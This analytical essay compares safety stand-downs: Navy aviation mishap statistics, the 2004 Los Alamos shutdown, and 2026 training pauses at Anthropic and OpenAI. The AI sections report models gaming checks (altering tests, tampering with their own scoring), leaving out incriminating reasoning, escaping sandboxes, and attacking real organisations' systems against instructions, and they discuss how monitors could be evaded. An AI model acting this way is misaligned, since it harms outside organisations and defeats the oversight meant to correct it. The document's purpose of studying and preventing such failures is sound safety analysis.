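The Navy classes an accident as a Class A mishap, its most serious category, if it kills someone, causes permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft or does at least $2.5 million of damage. The figures below for 2016 to 2025 come from Naval Safety Command (2026), and those for 2026 come from Amelia Walsh's *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* (2026). The US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so the October 2020 halt came in the first month of fiscal 2021.

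| Fiscal year | All Class A aviation mishaps | Flight mishaps in crewed aircraft | Stand-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 | 7 | |
| 2017 | 13 | 9 | |
| 2018 | 12 | 7 | |
| 2019 | 8 | 5 | |
| 2020 | 10 | 9 | |
| 2021 | 13 | 9 | October 2020 |
| 2022 | 15 | 10 | June 2022 |
| 2023 | 7 | 7 | |
| 2024 | 9 | 8 | |
| 2025 | 12 | 11 | |
| 2026 | 16 | 11 | |

The figures in the first column, which include drones and accidents on the ground, rose in the two years after fiscal 2020 and then fell by more than half after the 2022 pause. Looking at only one of the two halts could therefore make stand-downs seem either ineffective or very effective. Flight mishaps, which the halts were mainly meant to prevent, changed much less. They fell from 10 to 7 after the 2022 pause but were back up to 11 by 2025.

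Chance alone could produce changes of this size. Flight mishaps averaged 8.2 a year from 2016 to 2025. If they happened independently at that average rate, the yearly count would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 (the square root of 8.2). The actual figure was about 1.8, so the counts varied less than they usually would by chance. There is no evidence in these counts that either stand-down changed the underlying risk. Naval Safety Command similarly publishes upper and lower limits for each mishap rate and advises readers that a rate between them suggests no significant change.

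The 16 aviation mishaps in fiscal 2026 were the most since 2014, when there were 17. At an average of 10.7 a year, chance alone would produce 16 or more about once in 13 years. The rise looks larger as a rate, because the Navy seems to have flown fewer hours. By 25 August 2026 it had 2.12 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, against an average of 1.31 over the previous ten years. The Navy has not publicly named a single cause.

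The counts also combine very different events. In three of the nine flight mishaps up to late August 2026, an engine caught fire and the crew landed safely. A collision that destroyed two Growler jets counted as one mishap. A day spent discussing decisions in the cockpit might help prevent a collision but is less likely to prevent an engine fire.

Early figures can change too. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reported 14 serious aviation accidents in fiscal 2025, up from eight the year before. *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down?*, a post by the naval blogger cdrsalamander, raised the idea of another stand-down in response to the same numbers. By August 2026 Naval Safety Command was listing 12 mishaps for 2025 and nine for 2024, which reduced the increase from 75 per cent to about 33 per cent.

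### Why a fall after a stand-down proves little

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of naval stand-downs on accidents. The Navy grounds most of its units on the same day, so researchers have no similar units to compare them with. The Marine units stopped on different days in 2022, but all within 11 days. At its usual rate, the Marine Corps would expect far fewer than one serious flight mishap in that time.

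Comparing accidents before and after a stand-down is misleading because commanders call stand-downs after unusually bad periods. Such periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever anyone does, a tendency called regression to the mean.

Suppose that serious mishaps happen at random, independently of each other, and average two a quarter. This is close to the Navy's average for flight mishaps. The probability of exactly k mishaps in a quarter is then

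P(k) = e^−2 × 2^k / k!

which is the Poisson distribution with a mean of two. Five or more mishaps occur in about 5.3 per cent of quarters, or roughly once in five years. Suppose also that the Navy halts flying after every such quarter. The average number of mishaps in these bad quarters is

2 × P(4 or more) / P(5 or more) = 2 × 0.1429 / 0.0527 ≈ 5.4.

The next quarter is ordinary, with an average of two mishaps, so mishaps fall by about 63 per cent after a stand-down that has no effect. The quarter after the stand-down has fewer mishaps than the quarter before it about 96 per cent of the time, so almost every admiral who ordered one would see it appear to work.

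The Navy does not follow a rule this simple, and in 2020 two crashes in four days were enough to prompt a stand-down. But the same bias arises whenever people act because recent results have been unusually bad. The bias could also hide a real benefit. If a stand-down cut the risk by a quarter for three months, the expected number of mishaps would fall from 2 to 1.5, a difference nobody could detect after one stand-down or even several.

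### Two evaluations of longer programmes

The evidence is somewhat better for programmes that lasted for years. The Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center in Fallon, Nevada, specialised in advanced combat operations for carrier air wings. After a spike in serious flight mishaps in 1998, the centre reviewed its past mishaps using a system for classifying human errors and the conditions behind them. It then adopted a multi-part plan based on operational risk management, a method in which people identify a task's hazards and decide how to reduce them before starting it.

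Researchers compared the rate of Class A mishaps per flight hour in the ten years before the plan and the ten years after it. The rate fell by 84 per cent at the centre and by 21 per cent in the rest of the fleet, where the fall was not statistically significant. Relative to the rest of the fleet, the centre's rate fell by about 80 per cent (0.16 / 0.79 ≈ 0.20).

Comparing the centre with the fleet helps account for safer aircraft and other changes across the Navy. It does not remove regression to the mean, because the centre acted after a spike, but one bad year has a limited effect on a ten-year average. Even if half of the earlier decade's mishaps had happened in 1998, leaving that year out would still give a fall of about 70 per cent, assuming similar amounts of flying each year. The plan, or something else that changed at Fallon, probably reduced mishaps. The centre also had more room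 to improve than the rest of the fleet, and its rate was still higher afterwards (3.7 compared with 2.4).

In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense challenged the armed services to halve their mishap rates by the end of September 2005. None of them did, and some rates went up. Adamshick's doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, *Leadership and Safety Climate in High-Risk Military Organizations* (2007), examined the Navy's part in this effort. The Navy had asked the leaders of high-risk units, mainly in aviation, to adopt practices that it expected to improve the safety climate (how people in a unit see its attitude to safety) and so discourage unsafe behaviour.

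Adamshick analysed survey answers from 20,000 people in Navy and Marine squadrons that flew F/A-18 jets. The Navy's chosen practices correlated little with a better safety climate. He then studied four squadrons at one air station in more detail and found other programmes and leadership qualities that did correlate with it. He also found preliminary evidence that a better climate led to better safety performance, though four squadrons are too few to settle that question. Missing a target of 50 per cent also does not rule out a smaller improvement.

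The Fallon study counted mishaps, while Adamshick relied mainly on survey responses. Fallon's programme started from a detailed review of its own accidents, whereas the wider Navy's started from a target and a general theory about leadership. These different starting points may explain why Fallon did better, although the programmes differed in many other ways. A one-day halt after several unrelated crashes is more like the Navy-wide effort, because units stop before anyone has worked out what to fix.

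### Why Los Alamos stopped work

Los Alamos resembles the AI companies that paused work in 2026 more closely than a fighter squadron does, because it is a research organisation with many different projects. Its main job is to keep US nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions. In 2004 the University of California managed the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the most detailed account of the shutdown, *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

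On 7 July 2004 Los Alamos staff reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees in both cases had disregarded procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work with classified disks and similar media on 15 July. The next day he suspended all work at the laboratory except activities managers designated as critical.

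Nanos was also responding to earlier accidents. The laboratory listed 11 since April 2003, including one that contaminated two employees with plutonium and another in which a crane hit an overhead power line and nearly killed several workers. Managers also pointed to a rise in reportable safety, security and environmental incidents, from 81 in fiscal 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. But random variation could easily produce a rise of 17, because the difference between two such counts would have a standard deviation of about 13 if the incidents were independent. The attempted cover-ups were a better reason to worry than the rise in incidents, because managers cannot correct faults that staff hide from them.

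The laboratory had already halted some operations at its Plutonium Facility after the contamination in August 2003, and had not finished the corrective measures when the whole laboratory closed 11 months later. The head of NNSA's local office had discussed standing down one facility at a time, but he and the laboratory's managers had not agreed on a plan. He supported the full halt when it came.

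### Restart by level of risk

On 17 July, managers from the laboratory and NNSA began to sort the laboratory's work into 384 activities and give each a risk level. They then set stricter conditions for restarting the more dangerous work.

| Risk level | Activities | Examples | Who approved the restart | When all had approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | An associate director | 18 August 2004 |
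| 2 (moderate) | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial tasks | The director and the head of NNSA's local office | 16 December 2004 |
| 3 (high) | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | The same two people, after an extra independent review | 27 May 2005 |

For low-risk work, supervisors met each employee individually to make sure they were committed to the rules, and employees completed required reading and training. Teams doing more dangerous work had to assess it themselves and list the problems. A board of senior laboratory managers and NNSA officials then checked that each team had dealt with the urgent ones. Work with classified disks also needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy.

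These conditions served as exit criteria, although managers had to write them after work had stopped. They also let most activities restart within five weeks without waiting for the most hazardous ones. Many high-risk activities took more than six months to restart, and the stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005, a little over ten months after it began.

Managers could exempt an activity critical to the laboratory's mission or safety. Exempt work continued under special NNSA oversight and still had to go through the reviews for its level of risk. For example, the laboratory could send a nuclear fuel assembly to France, because officials believed a missed shipment would delay the project by several years and cost another $1 billion. One employee stayed in Greece to finish calibrating radiation detectors before the Athens Olympics.

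### The disputed cost

The laboratory estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, about 6 per cent of its operating costs of about $2 billion for fiscal 2004. NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million, or about 18 per cent. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate and that nobody could calculate the true cost, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time staff spent on the stand-down.

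Much of the gap between the laboratory's and NNSA's cost estimates came from how each treated work that had partly restarted. GAO gave the example of a unit with labour costs of $10,000 a day, whose staff spend 40 per cent of their time on low-risk work, 50 per cent on moderate-risk and 10 per cent on high-risk. The laboratory's method counts $6,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down once the low-risk work restarts, and $1,000 a day once the moderate-risk work has restarted too. NNSA's method counts the full $10,000 a day until the last high-risk activity restarts. NNSA also included $154 million for administration and other support, most of which the laboratory left out.

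The laboratory's method could miss costs as well. Some scientists who could not do their usual experiments wrote papers or worked through a backlog of safer projects. The laboratory counted this useful work as normal activity, even when staff would not otherwise have done it at that time. The estimate also left out the time of the 15 members of the board that reviewed restarts, who each spent at least four months on the process.

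In December 2004 NNSA asked staff to correct their time records back to October. The laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million, and NNSA dropped the request. The laboratory began recording stand-down time separately in January 2005, after most activities had restarted. GAO recommended that the Department of Energy require its contractors to set up accounting codes to track the cost of any future stand-down.

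### Effects on programmes and staff

Thousands of employees had to leave their normal work to search for the disks and take security training, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. Many were back at their usual jobs after a month. The laboratory fired two people and sent home several groups of visiting researchers who had come to use its high-strength magnets. Staff who ran weapons simulations later worked overtime to make up for two lost months.

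Most weapons programmes kept their final deadlines. Managers of a project to extend the life of a submarine warhead held the final design review three months late but still expected production to begin on time. To catch up, they cancelled some tests and left scientists less time to analyse others. Workers on another programme had to make 12 months' worth of plutonium parts in ten months. Programme managers told GAO that almost everything had recovered by the end of September 2005, and that test results had so far caused no trouble. But the tighter schedules left little time to deal with unexpected problems, and pressure to catch up can encourage people to skip safety steps.

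The halt at Los Alamos also disrupted other organisations. Sandia National Laboratories could not make 300 weapon components, at $75,000 each, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a necessary part. Some international nuclear inspectors went into the field without a training course that Los Alamos had cancelled. The halt also delayed safety work at the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. Pantex needed information that Los Alamos sent on classified disks to complete hazard analyses for two types of weapon, and it finished one about three months late and the other about six months late.

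### What the halt found

Investigators established that the two missing disks had never existed. Somebody had entered inventory numbers in the laboratory's records for disks that were never made. So one of the two events that prompted the shutdown was a clerical error, although the inventory was clearly unreliable and the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the mistake.

During the reviews, teams recorded 3,477 safety and security concerns, far more than the original incidents, and 430 of them needed correction before work could restart. Dividing the two cost estimates by the number of concerns gives about $35,000 to $106,000 per concern. This is only a rough guide to value, because a concern could be minor or potentially fatal, and ordinary inspections would have found some of them anyway. The estimates also exclude the cost of fixing the 3,047 concerns that teams left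 until after the restart, many of which were still open when the stand-down ended.

The laboratory also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and other items, and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central stores run by security specialists. This probably made real losses easier to notice. But after reports of missing items in late 2003, the laboratory had already cut its holdings from more than 80,000 to about 35,000 without closing completely.

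There is little sign that the halt quickly changed how people behaved. Laboratory officials told GAO that staff knew the rules but had long thought many of them too cumbersome and not really necessary. In March 2005, before the stand-down had officially ended, several employees breathed in radioactive contamination after taking off their safety equipment. In June two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids. One of them went to hospital but did not tell managers about the accident for seven weeks. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). These incidents show that dangerous habits persisted through ten months of reviews and training, though there might have been more incidents without the stand-down.

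Stopping the most hazardous work was easier to justify than stopping everything. The 430 urgent concerns came from a close look at work that could injure people or expose secrets, and some of that work would have been hard to inspect while it continued. But 341 of the 384 activities were low-risk. Halting them gave every employee a meeting and some training. These might have been worthwhile if the whole laboratory had a poor attitude to safety, but managers could have arranged both without stopping the work.

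A narrower halt at the same time cost much less. On 23 July 2004 the Department of Energy told all its sites to stop using classified disks and similar media until they had accounted for every item. Almost all resumed within six weeks. The sites other than Los Alamos reported a total cost of $13.2 million, although most had estimated their share and GAO could not verify the figures. The halt had one task and a clear condition for ending. Staff would not have found a faulty laser procedure through it, but they might have through the series of smaller stand-downs that NNSA's local manager had suggested.

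## Anthropic's training freeze and pauses in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, halted parts of its work several times in 2026. In April it stopped changing the environments in which it trains models and moved many engineers to security work. In the summer it paused some tests and training after models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. In November it delayed training its next model. These halts were narrower than the one at Los Alamos. The main public account of the April and summer halts is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026.

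### Faults in the training environments

A faulty RL environment may let a model score well without doing its task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead alter the test that checks the repair. Training then makes this cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, more likely. Some broken environments contain tasks that a model can complete only by cheating.

In February, Anthropic found a case of reward hacking while training a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model was adding notes addressed to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier saved copy of the model.

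By spring Anthropic was building environments faster than it could vet them. Automated tools reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide on each one the tools flagged. Faults appeared faster than staff could filter them out or fix them.

The company also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers check this text for signs of cheating. Anthropic tries hard to avoid such training because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. For example, if training penalises a model for writing that it will fake a test result, the model can learn to leave out that sentence and still fake the result.

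The damage is hard to detect afterwards, because a model that has learned to hide its reasoning may produce the same innocent text as a model that hides nothing. The take-off warning that some Northwest crews tested was ambiguous in the same way when it stayed silent. In the August post, Anthropic does not say what share of runs was affected or which models were involved.

### The April freeze

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month so that it could rebuild the shared software they run on. Several misconfigurations in that software had caused the accidental training on reasoning, and while tracing them, staff found other problems that had built up in messy code. Anthropic does not say that it stopped training during the freeze.

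The company introduced a common specification for environments and their rewards. It also added technical measures to make accidental training on reasoning less likely. These measures do not depend on anyone remembering a rule.

While the environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the software, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before reuse in training. During the freeze, staff flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in the production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

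Each environment had to be recertified before it could leave the freeze, much as Los Alamos restarted its activities one at a time. The freeze also lasted long enough for people to fix what they found, unlike the Navy's one-day halts. It clearly exposed many faults, but it is harder to establish whether the repairs made Anthropic's models behave better.

The company tested part of this question by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulations where another AI model played the outside world. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring and give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved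 as much in the simulated cybersecurity tests.

The experiment compared one model before and after the training, so it is good evidence that faulty environments can cause dangerous behaviour. But it used a higher concentration of them than the normal mix, where most environments had no flagged fault, so it is still unknown how much removing the faulty tenth helps. Anthropic suspects that its quality control may have prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in it may have contributed to the incidents that happened. Both may be true, but they cannot be tested against the record of incidents, because almost any record would be consistent with the two together.

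### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed true warnings about environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Its monitors missed other flawed environments.

Suppose a company has 1,000 environments, of which 100 are flawed. Its monitor flags 90 of the flawed ones, but also 20 per cent of the 900 sound ones, so reviewers receive 90 true warnings and 180 false ones. Because two warnings in three are false, conscientious reviewers might come to dismiss some of the true ones. If they dismiss one true warning in ten, 9 flawed environments stay in training, along with the 10 that the monitor missed.

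Reviewers who often see false alarms may start to expect them, just as some pilots saw controls in the positions they expected. Pressure to keep up with a growing queue would make this worse. Anthropic does not publish how many of its warnings are true or false, so outsiders cannot tell how closely its situation resembles the example.

The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning, and it expects that working more closely with the environments' owners will make the monitors more precise. It probably needs both changes, because stricter criteria alone would give reviewers more work on each false alarm, and a shortage of review time was one of the original problems.

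### Moving engineers to security

Also in early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences because it had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. The company's newest model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on a scale that existing controls could not handle.

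About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. The company does not publish the criteria or say how many teams took longer.

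The work included reducing how many accounts had permanent access to systems holding model weights (the numbers that make up a model) or customer data. Engineers also set the company's computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside companies. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally only had automated tools review a sample of the records afterwards.

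Like a checklist, exit criteria cover only what someone thought to include. A team could meet all of its criteria while a testing partner's machines were open to the internet.

### The summer pauses

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident occurred in April, the month the company began its security effort.

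All six runs were hacking exercises with fictional targets, in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company had noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have tested the connections beforehand, watched the runs live or read the records more thoroughly. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions.

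Anthropic judged what the models had understood partly from their written reasoning. In four runs, one model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Another considered whether its target was real and dismissed the idea, while a third stopped once it identified a target as real. These accounts are reliable only if the written reasoning is honest, which is one reason accidental training on it matters. The company later said it was also using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings directly.

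On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from its own tests. The model Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It later paused part of its RL training too. By 31 August, according to Anthropic, the position was as follows:

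| Work halted | Length of halt | What changed | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Not stated | New practices for testers | Resumed |
| Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | "Briefly" | Live monitoring, a review of past runs, stronger sandboxes | Resumed |
| Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Live monitoring | Most RL training resumed; some environments still halted |

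The new evaluation monitor checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to modify the version for RL training so that it would not give models an incentive to evade it. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught, which is much the same danger as with training on written reasoning.

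Some of the high-risk RL environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated monitor. As at Los Alamos, keeping these closed let the rest of the training resume without lowering the standard for the most dangerous part.

The review of past runs in Anthropic's own sandboxes found no case in which a model had broken through to outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but these were near misses because nothing outside was compromised. Anthropic was still fixing the misconfigurations at the end of August.

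### A checklist for outside testers

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic does not present them as a checklist, but they can be read as one:

1. The sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model itself. Testers verify this before every evaluation.
2. The keys that give access to the model are outside the sandbox.
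3. The model has already searched the sandbox for weaknesses under close human supervision, with no internet access.
4. The task is possible to complete.
5. The instructions state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
6. A monitor that has been given these limits is running, and can alert a person and end the exercise.

The first item addresses the main fault behind the July incidents and specifies when to make the check. The fourth makes the model less likely to look for another target, as it did in two of the three incidents after having trouble reaching the fictional one. In one of those two, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, but the list has no separate item for checking names.

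In the fifth item, Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording remains a valid instruction if somebody leaves a connection open, but the second becomes false, and a model may then treat the real internet as part of the simulation.

Some evaluations need internet access, as the UK institute's did, so the first item cannot protect them. Their safety then depends much more on the instructions and the monitor. Anthropic says it will work with the testers in these cases to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its limits.

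As a checklist, the practices leave out who confirms each item and what evidence that person must give. A tester could follow Degani and Wiener's advice to pilots and record the result of an attempted connection instead of ticking a box marked "sealed". It would also help if one organisation read out the items and the other answered, since in July each was mistaken about what the other had set up. Anthropic says that it follows the practices and that outside evaluations have resumed with them in place, but gives no figures on how often testers complete them. Ontario's experience with surgical checklists suggests that a commitment to use a list is weak evidence by itself.

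### What Anthropic said in August

OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training on 18 August. The next day, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that Anthropic had said the previous Friday it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios presented the two companies as publicly diverging on safety.

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. It did not give exact dates, but the pause lasted several weeks, began after the discoveries of 23 July and had mostly ended by 31 August. It was therefore probably still under way, or had only just ended, when the company made its earlier statement.

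The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. The earlier one concerned whether the models' growing abilities required a general pause, while the halt covered only certain environments. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused these to gain time to introduce live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Some coverage made the halt sound broader than it was. For example, Nolan (2026) described it in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* as a pause in the training of unreleased models.

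Still, the earlier statement was misleading. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary in the same month that it was adding missing safeguards, and it had stopped some work to add them. Readers who compared the two companies in mid-August could not have known this.

### Promises to rehearse incidents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the policy's first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

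By May 2025 the policy also included a promise about drills. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, committed the company to writing procedures for three kinds of incident: a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe weakness in a model already in use. It added: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." It did not say how often the company would hold them, who would take part or whether it would publish the results.

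The promise is missing from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on Anthropic's website in December. Its governance section lists eight commitments, including anonymous reporting and a yearly outside review, but none mentions incident procedures or exercises. Anthropic probably removed the promise when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, since the notes on later changes do not mention the removal.

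Anthropic may still hold drills without promising to, but neither of its posts about the summer incidents mentions one, and outsiders can no longer point to a public commitment when asking for results. The speed of its response in July is mildly reassuring, because it stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. But it took up to three months to notice the earliest incidents. A drill that began with a deliberately misconfigured test environment could have shown whether anyone would notice this kind of problem.

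The company has also loosened its commitments to pause. In version 2.2 it promised to pause training if a model reached a certain level of capability before the required security was ready. It now commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The year's halts seem to have been decisions of this kind. Like the Navy, the company has no published threshold for calling one.

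### The November delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the main purpose was to allow time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay.

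Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It set this condition in advance, but the announcement included no measurable standard, and the company alone will judge its progress. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pressure of such close competition may also make a company too easily satisfied, which is a reason to want a precise standard.

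The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of technical staff had moved from developing capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were moving.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. The wait is meant to slow a process in which each model speeds up the creation of the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He described the 14-day wait as an experiment and said the period might grow longer. Unlike the other halts, this one will recur after each major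 model without anyone having to decide that something has gone wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down enough to develop AI safely. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### How far outsiders can verify the results

Almost every figure about these halts comes from Anthropic. Its admissions are fairly credible, because a company has little reason to falsely claim that it dismissed warnings or failed to monitor its testers. Its claims of success need more support. "Over 10 per cent" of environments could mean dozens or thousands, and a flagged environment might have had a trivial fault or one that taught a model to cheat.

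Amodei also said that the November delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is over five times the number of concerns that Los Alamos recorded, but the laboratory also reported how many of its concerns were urgent. Without a similar breakdown, the 18,000 could be mostly minor faults found by an automated search. All these figures are process measures, and Anthropic has not shown how much the halts reduced harm.

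Some outside checks exist. The UK institute reported its own incident independently, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to review the summer's events. Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Each report must cover noteworthy changes in the company's safety practices, including temporary ones, and show where the company has redacted the public version. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, so it would be hard to conceal that a public version was seriously misleading.

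The policy's yearly outside review is less useful for this purpose because it covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Outside review of a risk report is required only in limited circumstances, such as when the report covers models above a high capability threshold and the public version omits important information.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", with companies using the extra time to add serious preventive controls. Anthropic has also called for verifiable, coordinated pacing across the industry. In the meantime, it could make its own halts easier to verify by publishing their dates, their exit criteria and the number of serious faults found.

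## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted work on its most capable models three times in 2026. It first withdrew staff access to a model that had broken out of its sandbox. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning training. In September it stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days, after an automatic stop failed and a model kept running for about two and a half hours.

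### A pause in staff access

The first halt involved a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods. A few months earlier, it had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened when a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring.

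Earlier models usually gave up when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. In another case it got round a security scanner while trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and wrote openly that it was doing so. OpenAI's existing tests had not covered such behaviour. Its controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

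OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. The leak did no obvious harm, but stopping the model could not have undone it.

OpenAI then paused internal use of the model, but does not say how long the pause lasted or whether anyone kept access. During the pause, staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user.

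Before restoring limited access, staff replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The Navy's one-day halts included no such test for improvement. But OpenAI gives no catch rate or pass mark. It also acknowledges that a model may not attempt the same thing twice, so a replay without trouble might show only that the model behaved differently. Replaying old failures is also a poor way to tell whether the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

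One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out and did nothing. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations would call this a near miss and want to know what would have happened if the command had worked.

By 20 July, several weeks after access returned, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt by the model to get round the safeguards. The incident that led to the August pause arose in evaluations, not staff use.

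### The two-week pause in August

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

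A second reason for the pause was Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states in its summary that a model at the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if the company has no plan to release it. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because a company without those safeguards would have to stop development until it had them.

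OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the incident was clearly one of the causes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 18 August, names it first among the developments that made the work more urgent, and the company stopped some research immediately after it. The announcement describes several halts with different conditions:

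| Work | Position on 18 August | Steps before restart |
|---|---|---|
| RL training of the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped after the Hugging Face incident; some had resumed | A separate decision on each workload |
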